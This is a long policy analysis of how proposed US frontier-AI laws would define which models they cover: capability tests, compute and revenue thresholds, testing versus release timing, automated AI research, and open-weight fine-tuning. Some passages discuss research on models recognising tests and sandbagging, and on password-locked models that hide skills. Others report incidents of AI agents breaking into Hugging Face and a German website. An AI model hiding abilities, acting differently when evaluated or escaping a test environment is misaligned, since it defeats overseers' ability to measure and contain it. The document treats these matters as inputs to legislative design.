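A good test result can prove that a model has an ability, but a poor one may mean that the model lacks it, that the testers did not try hard enough, or that the model held back.

Models can often tell a test from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to come from a test. Given one item from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test item as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for human judges and 50 per cent for guessing. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would in real use, but it must be able to tell the two apart before it can limit bad behaviour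 to real use.

Deliberate underperformance is also possible. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge. The models' scores on those questions fell, while their scores on general tests held up. Because the models were following instructions, the experiment mainly shows that a dishonest developer could make a model underperform on dangerous-capability tests.

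Testers can recover some hidden abilities by training a model further. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often brought the skill back without the password, but fine-tuning was less reliable when testers had no good examples. A law that relied on tests would therefore need to let testers fine-tune the model, which requires much more access than an ordinary customer gets.

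A model's score depends on how much effort goes into testing it, even when nobody is hiding anything. Suppose a law covers any model that solves at least half of 20 hacking tasks, and a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each task on one attempt. With one attempt per task, it solves about 2 and is not covered. With ten attempts per task, its chance of solving each one rises to 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent, so it solves about 13 and is covered. This assumes that each attempt is independent, but in practice some tasks are beyond a model however often it tries. Better tools and more inference compute can also change a score, so a threshold means little unless the law or a standard fixes the amount of effort.

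Chance also affects whether a model is covered. A model that solves each task 60 per cent of the time will score below 10 out of 20 in about 13 per cent of test runs. If its developer can run the test three times and report only the lowest score, the chance of escaping coverage rises to about 34 per cent. Requiring developers to report every run would remove this advantage.

A positive result can therefore carry more legal weight than a negative one. Congress could safely let one convincing demonstration bring a model under the law. It should exempt a developer only after requiring a record of how hard the testers tried: which version of the model they used, how many attempts they allowed, which tools they gave it, and whether they fine-tuned it.

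These proposals would need common tests before they could work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on prerequisites that the blueprint does not state.

### Vagueness and notice

American courts can refuse to enforce a law so vague that people must guess what it means or officials can apply it however they like. Courts are usually more lenient with business regulation than with criminal law, because companies can hire lawyers and ask agencies for guidance. But the safest option is a definition that developers can apply themselves.

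"Capable of causing catastrophic harm" leaves at least five questions open.

| Question | Answer that covers fewer models | Answer that covers more models |
|---|---|---|
| Who is using the model? | Someone without training | Anyone, including a team of experts |
| How much must it help? | Far more than existing models and public sources | At all |
| Which version counts? | The one customers get, which refuses dangerous requests | The one without safeguards |
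| How hard do testers try? | One attempt, with no extra tools | Many attempts, with tools and fine-tuning |
| What is a catastrophe? | Thousands of deaths | A day without power in one city |

The answers in the middle column might exclude every model on the market, while those in the right-hand column might include hundreds. The 2023 order settled one of these questions by covering models regardless of any safeguards their developers had added.

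A developer cannot read a classified threshold, even if the definition is precise. That is tolerable in a voluntary programme, where a company that guesses wrong breaks no law. If Congress attached daily fines to such a threshold, a developer could be penalised under a standard it was not allowed to see.

The June order's offer to answer developers' questions would help, but the order sets no deadline for a reply and does not protect a company that relies on the answer. A statute could require an answer within, say, 30 days and bar penalties for anything a developer did in relying on that answer. The statute would also need a rule for models that change status after release. A customer might find a prompting method that makes a two-year-old model good at hacking, and the developer would then need time to comply.

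Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, argues against any fixed rules. He said, according to The Straits Times, that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" the process of creating it was complete. He exaggerates, but test scores do become outdated faster than Congress can amend a law. Congress could specify the types of danger and the seriousness of the harm in the statute, and leave the scores and the amount of testing effort to a published standard that an agency updates.

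*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes something close to a capability definition. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish a scale of AI hazard levels within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would have its own safeguards. The scale is based on the federal hazard categories for nuclear facilities and biosafety levels for laboratories. The comparison has limits, because a nuclear facility's operator can measure how much material it holds, while an AI developer has to discover what its model can do.

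Until such a scale or NIST's standards existed, a law based on them would either cover no models or leave developers to guess which ones it covered. The 2023 order dealt with the same delay by setting an interim threshold of 10^26 operations, and Cantwell's framework would need something similar for its duties to apply from the start.

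## September to December 2026: who the newest bills would cover

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three new plans for regulating frontier models:

- the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy
- the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December
- a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Trahan.

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Their coverage differs most clearly in timing. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company's own staff use a model, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before release.

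Hashim and colleagues give no compute threshold, size test or capability test for any of the three bills, and do not say who could change one. The bill texts were not available for the table, so a bill marked "not available" may still contain the clause. The last two rows show proposals with known figures.

| Proposal | Compute or cost test | Size or capability test | When review or coverage begins |
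|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Not available | Not available | Testing before internal or external deployment |
| MONITOR Act (introduced) | Not available | Not available | Approval before release |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Not available; more than 10^26 operations in July | Not available; tiers by revenue and AI spending in July | Not available; from the start of training in July |
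| AI Kill Switch Act (introduced) | More than $100 million in training compute | At least $500 million earned from the system in the prior year | Once the company offers the system to others |
| National AI Charter Act (framework) | None reported | Company value of $1 billion decides who grants the charter | Charter needed to operate; high-risk systems need approval before release |

In the same months, Senators Warner, Schatz and Kim proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. On 29 September, Senator Cruz blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board and give it 45 days' access to models before release. It is unclear whether these are the same bill, and the clauses defining which AI systems they would cover were not available.

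Under any trigger, the board would need to know at least 45 days before release that a model is covered. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September, access would have had to start on 20 July, 18 days before OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a critical cyber capability.

### What "frontier" leaves open

The sponsors' public descriptions are too general to work as coverage clauses. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) refers to "frontier models" and "frontier labs", and promises a law "built to adapt as the technology changes". Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, refers to the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had called for a law requiring independent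 monitors at "all companies". He was probably thinking of large developers that might not accept monitors voluntarily, but his wording would also cover a start-up with ten employees.

Press descriptions can mislead too. The July text of the FRONTIER Act sets duties by training compute and by the developer's revenue and AI spending, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, writes that the duties would depend on what a system can do.

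The right threshold also depends on the duties attached to it. The MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, so a harmless model above the threshold could not go on sale without approval. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues, so covering the same model by mistake would probably do less harm.

Suppose Congress set the licensing threshold at 10^26 operations, and each review occupied one team for 60 days. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies about 23 new models above that threshold in 2027. Reviewing them all would take 1,380 team-days, enough to occupy nearly four teams all year. A threshold of 10^25 would require many more teams or leave developers waiting. The MONITOR Act would rely on independent verification organisations, which could hire more staff as demand grew, though a new organisation might struggle to find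 qualified people.

The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies. The number of evaluators needed would depend more on how many companies the law covered than on how many models each one trained. At eight evaluators per company, ten companies would need 80, and an eleventh would need eight more even if it trained only one model a year. This is a practical reason to combine a model threshold with a test of the developer's size, however the sponsors draft it.

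A summary of the duties in the revised FRONTIER Act would not show whether the bill keeps an important July clause, which lets an official raise the thresholds but not lower them.

### A revenue test for each system

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, dates from July, but he wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. It would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. An operator offering the system to others would be covered only if it had also earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

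The cost test resembles the one in California's SB 1047 but doesn't also require 10^26 operations. At the H100 price used earlier, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so the bill could cover a model slightly below the usual 10^26 threshold, at least until computing gets cheaper.

The revenue test is more unusual because it is based on sales of the individual system, while the tests in the state laws and the July FRONTIER Act are based on the developer's total revenue. A company that sells three separate systems, each earning $400 million a year, has $1.2 billion in revenue but no system above Lieu's threshold. Merging two of them into one product could bring that product under the law.

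New systems would also not be covered at first, as new companies would not have been under the June draft. Suppose a company releases a model in March 2027, earns $1 billion from it and replaces it in November. If "prior year" means the previous calendar year, the law would first cover the old version in January 2028, after most customers had stopped using it. The replacement would not yet be covered because it would have earned almost nothing in 2027.

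This result depends on what counts as one system. If the whole chatbot service is the system, its revenue carries over when the company changes the model behind it, and a new model is covered from its first day. If each model is a separate system, a new model is never covered until it has earned enough revenue of its own. The first reading makes more sense for a law about keeping control of a service, but it would complicate the cost test because the service may combine several models. Congress could solve both problems by applying the cost test to any model in the service and the revenue test to the service as a whole.

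The case for this approach is that it identifies systems with many users, where an emergency shutdown would matter most. It works less well as a test of danger, because a model can attack a computer network before anyone has paid to use it.

### Incidents that begin in a test

Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The model had not been released, and OpenAI said the incident happened "during an internal evaluation which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation".

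That breach would probably have fallen outside the bill for three reasons. The bill covers systems that a company offers to third parties, and OpenAI was not yet offering this one. Because the model was unreleased, it also had no revenue of its own from the previous year. Finally, an incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses.

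The last exclusion, for testing, is open to interpretation because "outside of" might refer to where the harm occurs or to the activity that caused it. Hugging Face's computers were not part of OpenAI's test, so the break-in arguably occurred outside it, even though the test was still running. But the bill would not cover the breach even if the exclusion were read that way or removed, because the model still would not be a covered system.

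Lawmakers have a sound reason to treat tests differently. Testers want models to attempt dangerous things, and a company that had to report every attempt might run fewer tests. If a developer ran 50,000 tests a month and the model tried to break out in 1 per cent of them, the developer would have to file 500 reports a month, most of them about attempts that the test environment stopped.

A better exclusion would depend on whether the effects stayed inside the test. Companies would not have to report an attempt that failed to reach anyone else's computer, but they would have to report a break-in at another company, whatever the agent was doing when the break-in began. This would give companies a reason to isolate their tests properly without discouraging them from testing.

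The breach was one of several incidents that summer. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) describes how OpenAI models hacked into a German website in May and turned it into a message board for each other. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials learned of the hack weeks before the public did and kept it quiet. Lieu's bill would require a report within 15 days, but only for a covered incident involving a covered system. The deadline would not have applied if the models were unreleased or were taking part in a structured test.

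Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the four original cosponsors of July's FRONTIER Act (*Congress moves at tech pace*), tried to address the problem through that bill. In August he pressed for a September committee vote and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Containment here means keeping a model under test from reaching outside systems.

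A containment duty needs to take effect earlier than most testing duties. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal deployment. If "deployment" means putting a model to ordinary use, a company could comply and still let the model escape during a test. Government evaluators would face the same danger in their own tests. To prevent an incident like the one at Hugging Face, containment rules would have to apply from the first time anyone lets the model act on a computer.

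Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let the government block a model's use as well as its release. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the government could do this only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. These thresholds are much clearer than "catastrophic harm", but someone would still have to estimate the damage before it happened.

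Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading companies has caused losses on that scale. An escape from a test could therefore be serious enough to report without meeting the standard for blocking a model. Congress should set the two thresholds separately, because the Commerce Department can learn a lot from a small break-in that may not justify a court order to withdraw a model.

### Training, internal use and release

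The three starting points can be far apart. Suppose a company that has never trained a frontier model begins a large training run on 1 March. On 1 May it starts testing an early version in an isolated network, and on 10 May the model escapes from that network. Training ends in June, employees begin using the model for their work on 1 July, and the company releases it to the public on 1 October.

A duty that begins at release would start almost five months after the incident, and one that begins at internal use would start 52 days after it. Only a duty attached to training could already be in force, depending on its wording. If the run is due to use 1.2 × 10^26 operations but has used 7 × 10^25 by 10 May, the model has not yet crossed the 10^26 threshold. A law would already apply if it covered runs that the developer expects to cross the threshold, but not if it covered only models that a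 developer "has trained" above it.

If the trigger is based on the company, the timing matters less for a developer that has already trained a frontier model, though it still matters for newcomers. Under the July FRONTIER Act, an established developer keeps its status while it works on its next model. The government therefore knows which company to watch before the new model exists, although some duties, such as publishing a report, may not apply until release. OpenAI had sold powerful models for years before the Hugging Face breach, so a company-based trigger would have identified it in advance.

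Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licence as a condition of release. If no other clause covers earlier stages, a company could use an unapproved model internally indefinitely. The licence would then protect customers from a dangerous product, but would do little about a stolen model, an employee who misuses a model, or an agent that attacks another company from the developer's own network.

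Release has one advantage as a trigger for testing, since outsiders can usually see its date. Internal use often begins gradually. A few engineers may ask the model to fix code during training, then a larger group tries it, and hundreds of staff may be using it before a manager announces that they can. The SAFE AI Act requires tests before internal deployment, so it needs to define that term. It could count deployment as beginning when anyone uses the model for work other than training or testing it, even if only one team has access. A rule that applied only after the whole company had access would be easier to follow but would miss the most experimental uses.

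Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would start even earlier. In an outline he published on 30 November, he proposed mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or deploy them internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. An assessment before training has to rely on the company's plans, the capabilities of its previous models and the security of its systems, because the new model does not yet exist to be tested.

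The new model's capabilities can't be measured before it is trained, so a law would have to base the trigger for such an assessment on planned compute, the developer's size, or perhaps the tested abilities of the developer's previous model. If Anthropic's last model could plan a cyberattack, for instance, a law could require an assessment before the company trained a successor with more compute. But a new company has no previous model to test, so the law would still need a threshold based on compute or spending.

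The same difficulty affects a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI, which Casar describes as AI "too powerful for humans to control". To prevent anyone from building such a system, the ban would have to apply during training, when a company cannot easily tell whether people could control the finished model. The bill would therefore need measurable warning signs, or a lower limit that stopped development well before the forbidden ability appeared. A lower limit would also stop some systems that people could control.

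### When AI systems help to build new models

Companies increasingly want AI systems to help design and train later ones. If each new model speeds up work on its successor, a process called recursive self-improvement, abilities may grow faster than people can test them. Hashim and colleagues say the SAFE AI Act is the first bill to address this directly.

It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, make companies keep within limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

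On the wording they quote, these powers add duties for companies that develop frontier models but do not extend the law to new companies. The duties could also affect systems that are not frontier models. Suppose a company uses a research agent trained with 9 × 10^24 operations to design a model that will need 3 × 10^26. The agent is far below 10^26, but its work is plausibly an input to developing a frontier model. CAISI could require people to approve the agent's decisions, even though nobody had to test the agent before using it.

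A second company might use the same agent to design a model that needs only 2 × 10^25 operations to train. If the final act set its threshold at 10^26, the limits on automated research would not apply to this company. That could matter a great deal if the agent was good enough at finding efficient training methods. The better it became at this, the further its models would fall below the threshold.

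To cover the second company, Congress would have to include systems of any size that can carry out AI research largely by themselves. As with other capability-based definitions, a company would have to test a system's abilities to learn whether the law required testing it. Congress could reduce this problem by basing coverage on how a company uses its systems. A company that let an agent choose and run training experiments without human approval would have to notify CAISI, and it would know whether it was doing so without measuring the agent's abilities.

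The revised FRONTIER Act may treat this subject differently, but Hashim and colleagues describe no comparable power in it and call it the least prescriptive of the three bills. If its new text only requires developers to report on automated research, it would add a duty without changing which companies are covered. If the text also adds systems that automate research to the definition of a frontier model, the bill would cover more companies.

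The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how AI systems research and develop later models, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. This monitoring can begin with a broad description of what it covers, because a mistake in applying it does developers little harm, but a duty on developers to stop or wait needs a more exact description.

Under Amodei's outline, companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using powerful new models to develop more advanced successors. During that period, customers could use a new model to help write letters, but its maker could not use it to help train the next version. As in S. 3312, coverage would depend on how the model is used, but here the covered use is AI research.

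"Use to develop a successor" could mean several things. An engineer might accept a few lines of code the model suggests, ask it to compare two training methods, or let it run hundreds of experiments overnight. A ban on all three would keep ordinary programming tools from much of a company's staff. Limiting the ban to the last use would target the danger more closely, but a company could avoid it by having an employee press a button after every experiment. The SAFE AI Act's term "meaningful" oversight has the same weakness unless CAISI specifies what the employee must know and be able to refuse.

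### A law that starts eighteen months later

The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency halting powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this the proposal's biggest problem.

The delay also affects which models the act covers. If it became law on 1 March 2027, most duties would begin in September 2028. If it also used a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, about 70 models would be above the threshold by then, nearly three times as many as at the end of 2026, based on Kumar and Manning's median forecast and assuming steady growth during 2028. CAISI might start with a much larger group than Congress had in mind.

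At the same time, the number of dangerous models below the line might grow. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, performance that took 10^26 operations at enactment would take about 7 × 10^24 after 18 months. Congress could deal with both changes by having CAISI review the line shortly before the duties began and letting it raise or lower the line within limits set in the statute.

If Congress left CAISI to define "frontier model" during those 18 months, the Secretary would have an emergency power to halt models before it was settled which ones the power covered. Congress could fill that gap with an interim definition in the statute.

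### State laws with wider coverage

None of the three new proposals would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. Trahan's proposal, as summarized on 19 November, would set a federal minimum, overriding weaker state laws but keeping those that protect people more. The July FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on the subjects it covered.

This could keep some developers covered after a federal threshold left them out, but "stronger" is ambiguous. Suppose federal law requires outside audits above 10^26 operations, and a state requires only a published report, starting at 10^25. The state law covers more developers but requires less of them. It would be the only one of the two laws to cover a developer using 5 × 10^25 operations, but it would be weaker than the federal law for a developer using 2 × 10^26.

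A court could compare the two laws as a whole and strike down the state's, which would leave the smaller developer with no duties. Or it could compare them separately for each developer and leave the state law in force between 10^25 and 10^26. Congress could settle this by stating that a law covering additional models or companies counts as more protective. Developers would then have to check each state's threshold as well as the federal one, the burden that supporters of a national standard want to avoid.

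### A charter based on company value

Representative Pramila Jayapal released a framework for her National AI Charter Act on 1 October. The act would require AI companies to have a public charter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and a smaller one would get its charter from a new federal authority.

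The $1 billion figure therefore determines who approves a company but does not exempt anyone. Coverage depends mostly on the term "AI company", which the framework does not define. A laboratory that trains large models is clearly one. A hospital that trains software to read X-rays could be one, and so could a three-person firm whose app sends every question to OpenAI. Because there is no size exemption, a broad definition would require that firm to obtain a charter before operating.

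The definition also affects large companies that do much more than AI. Amazon rents out computing infrastructure and develops its own Nova models. The framework would bar a company from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems, and would keep chartered companies out of retail. If all of Amazon counted as an AI company, it would have to give up much of its business. If only a subsidiary counted, Congress would need rules to decide which assets and how much of the group's value belonged to that subsidiary.

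A test based on company value would at least cover a rich laboratory with no sales. Safe Superintelligence, for example, would need approval from Congress if investors valued it at $1 billion or more, but Lieu's revenue test would not cover it.

But a company's value can change quickly. A listed company worth $1.02 billion falls to $969 million if its shares lose 5 per cent. A private company has no daily share price, so its value is usually estimated from its last sale of shares. If an investor pays $90 million for a tenth of the company, the implied value is $900 million; at $100 million, it is $1 billion. Charters would last ten years, so the authority could choose to measure value only when a company applied for a charter or sought to renew it. That would be simpler, but a small laboratory could become one of the largest in the country years before its charter came up for renewal.

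A charter applies to the company at every stage of its work. Jayapal's framework would require companies to identify and prevent systemic risks, and that duty could cover how they contain models during tests. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. The approval rule alone would come too late for an incident like the Hugging Face breach, but the company-level duty could cover it.

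### What happens when this Congress ends

Bills that have not become law lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. That would end the MONITOR Act a month after Schiff introduced it, along with Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938, the July FRONTIER Act and Lieu's bill. Their sponsors would have to reintroduce them under new bill numbers and could change the definitions. Frameworks and discussion drafts do not lapse, because nobody has introduced them.

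In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and said Congress could combine the bill with other AI bills for a December vote. Lieu also argued for action before the session ended. But Congress was due to adjourn before Christmas, according to Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026). By 26 November, Trahan had published a summary of her revised bill but not its text. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft on 4 December.

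Democrats will control both chambers in January. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The Senate majority is four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate on a bill. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 senators and, if every member voted, 290 representatives. Even with every Democrat in favour, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

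Any definition will therefore probably need Republican support. The SAFE AI Act already has a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Obernolte had not joined Trahan's revised bill by early December, though Trahan said they were still talking. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes interest in AI safety in both parties, but also describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

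The definition of a covered model could also depend on which committees handle the bills. Lieu's bill is before the Homeland Security Committee, while the July FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce and to Science. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders oppose one because they want to keep control of bills in their own areas. If they block it, different committees could approve different definitions, which the House would have to reconcile before a final vote.

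## Open-weight models and those who modify them, 2023 to 2026

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Neither S. 2938 nor the July FRONTIER Act exempts such models, and the definition in S. 5616 has no exception for them. The only known federal exemption is in the Trump administration's voluntary review programme, which excludes open-weight models, according to the Wall Street Journal.

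### What the bills say about publishing parameters

Under S. 2938, a developer deploys a covered system when it provides access to the system outside its own custody, "including by releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". The bill does not define "open-source". Strictly, the term implies a licence allowing any use, so some open-weight models would not qualify. The distinction makes little difference, because the bill gives open-source release only as an example of providing access.

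The fine for an unlawful release is less clear. A developer cannot withdraw parameters that others have copied, whereas a company that only sells access to a chatbot can switch it off. The bill sets a fine of at least $1 million "per day of the violation" but does not say whether the violation ends when the developer takes down its own copy. Deploying is an "action taken by" the developer, which suggests that the violation does end then. If it continues for as long as copies circulate, the minimum fine after a year is $365 million.

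The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". People can freely modify and copy a model only if they have its parameters, so the definition plainly covers an open release.

The Act also covers a company that first sells access to a model and later publishes its parameters. It lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, which requires a new public report. This makes sense because the company may have relied on filters on its own servers when it judged the model safe, and a downloaded copy runs without them. But a change counts only if it "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk, and the company might argue that its release does not. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to set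 criteria.

The Act requires a large developer's safety framework to protect "nonpublic model weights", so an open-weight developer need not guard parameters it has already published. The incident rules are not limited to nonpublic weights. They require a developer to file a report within 72 hours of learning of "unauthorized" access to, or modification of, a frontier model's parameters. If a licence forbids removing safeguards and someone posts a version without them, the modification is arguably unauthorised, and the developer of a popular model might have to report hundreds of such modifications.

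The other proposals say less about open-weight models, or their terms are unclear.

| Proposal | Published parameters | Those who modify a model |
|---|---|---|
| S. 3312 (2023) | Coverage depends on use, whether or not the parameters are public | Coverage depends on use |
| S. 5616 (2024) | No exception in the definition | Anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model is a developer |
| S. 2938 (2025) | Release counts as deployment | Anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system is a developer |
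| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Studies of open-source models; no exemption reported | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Release counts as deployment | Original training and later modification count together |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | No exemption reported, but the revenue test leaves out most models that developers give away | Unclear |
| SAFE AI Act, MONITOR Act and revised FRONTIER Act | Unclear | Unclear |

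The studies in the June draft concern cybersecurity, according to *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The studies would not change which models the draft covers.

Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act includes a shutdown requirement that a developer cannot meet for copies of its model on other people's computers. The bill mostly avoids this problem through its revenue test, because a developer that gives a model away rarely earns $500 million a year from it. The test therefore excludes most open-weight models, even though they are the hardest to shut down.

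Rep. Sara Jacobs's office did not mention open-weight models when it announced the SAFE AI Act's outline. Jacobs promised "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models", but an order under that authority would do little about copies people had already downloaded. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and so before people could download copies, provided that the requirement applies to open releases.

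### A start-up that fine-tunes a downloaded model

Suppose a start-up downloads a general-purpose model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. It fine-tunes the model on building regulations, using 10^22 operations, and sells access to architects in several states. The modified model can still do everything else the original could.

At the H100 price used for SB 1047, the original training cost about $278 million and the start-up's fine-tuning cost about $14,000. The fine-tuning added 0.005 per cent to the model's training compute.

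Under S. 2938, the start-up is probably a covered developer. The model it downloaded was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and three verbs in the bill's definition of a developer might describe what the start-up does.

- **Substantially modifies.** The bill does not say how to measure a modification. By compute the change is trivial, but a small amount of training can greatly change how a model behaves. Knowledge of building regulations is probably not a substantial change to a general-purpose model. Removing its refusal to discuss weapons might be.
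- **Produces.** An AI system is "a particular model", and the fine-tuned version is arguably a new one. If the original training counts towards its total, the start-up has produced a system above the threshold.
- **Owns.** The start-up has its own copy of the parameters, but the licence may leave the rights in the original model with its developer. A court would have to decide whether having a copy amounts to owning the system.

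The start-up's best reply is that "substantially" would mean nothing if every small change made someone a producer. A court might accept that, but relying on it would be a large risk for a company with a few employees, since the minimum fine for one day is about 70 times what the start-up spent on fine-tuning.

Compliance would also be awkward, because the start-up has only the training data it added. Under the bill, the Energy Department's requests "may include" training data, so the department could accept just the parameters and the new data. If it insisted on the original training data, the start-up could not comply and so could not lawfully sell its product.

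**The FRONTIER Act probably does not cover the start-up, but the text is ambiguous.** A model's compute total includes its original training run and any later fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The modified model's total is therefore 2.0001 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model.

A frontier developer, however, is an entity that has trained such a model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold. The start-up itself used only 10^22 operations. Every frontier model is above the threshold by definition, so the quoted words would be redundant if training any part of one were enough. This supports the view that the start-up is not a frontier developer.

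The opposing argument is that the definition of a frontier developer refers to the rule for counting compute, which includes the original run and does not require the same company to have carried out both stages. But the rule would still have a purpose if only the start-up's own operations counted, because it would stop a company from training its own model in two stages and treating them separately.

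The wider reading would produce odd results if, for example, the original developer stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and the start-up spent about $2.8 million adding 2 × 10^24. The start-up would be a frontier developer, but the company that did 98 per cent of the training would not. The start-up might not know it had become a frontier developer, because many developers publish a model's parameters without saying how much data they used to train it.

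The consequences would be much lighter than under S. 2938. The start-up would be in the base tier, which does not require testing. Before selling access, it would have to publish a report that includes the model's release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. If someone stole its modified parameters, it would also have to report the theft to the government, even though anyone could download the nearly identical original for free.

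Congress could remove the ambiguity by adding a few words. "An entity that itself used more than 10^26 operations" would exclude the start-up, and "including operations used by others" would cover it.

### A separate threshold for modifiers

California's SB 1047 instead sets separate thresholds for fine-tuning a covered model, at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. The start-up's fine-tuning uses 1/3,000 of the threshold compute and costs about 1/700 of the threshold amount.

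The table applies the three texts to companies that fine-tune the same downloaded model with different amounts of compute. Under the FRONTIER Act, the result depends on whether the company must count the model's original training.

| Fine-tuning | Cost | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act, original counts | FRONTIER Act, original does not count | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 operations | $14,000 | Probably covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
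| 4 × 10^25 operations | $56 million | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 1.2 × 10^26 operations | $167 million | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

SB 1047 gives the most sensible results here because it excludes the small start-up but covers a company that spends $56 million retraining someone else's model. The narrower reading of the FRONTIER Act would not cover that company.

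A federal version of SB 1047's threshold for modified models would need some changes. The threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations is 15 per cent of the original training compute for a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, but only 3 per cent for one trained with 10^27. A threshold set as a percentage of the original compute would rise with larger models, though a modifier could apply it only if the original developer published that figure. The law should also specify how the threshold applies when several companies modify a model in turn. If four companies each add 10^25 operations, their combined 4 × 10^25 exceeds SB 1047's threshold, but no single company reaches it.

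Merging causes a similar problem. A company can combine the parameters of two models with hardly any computation. If training each model took 6 × 10^25 operations, the merged model draws on a total of 1.2 × 10^26, but no single training run was that large. The FRONTIER Act mentions merging in its clause on emergency orders but not in its definition of a frontier model.

Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Removing a model's safeguards may take far less training than teaching it a new subject, just as a little fine-tuning often restored hidden skills in the password experiments. A compute threshold high enough to exempt the start-up will also exempt someone who deliberately removes safeguards.

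SB 1047 would have required the original developer of a covered model to take precautions to prevent "unsafe post-training modifications", according to *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick. A company that keeps its model's parameters private can do this by controlling who fine-tunes the model and how, but it has little control over modifications once it publishes them. The threshold would therefore have protected small modifiers partly by leaving the responsibility with the company that published the model, which was one reason supporters of open models opposed the bill.

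### Should open-weight models be exempt?

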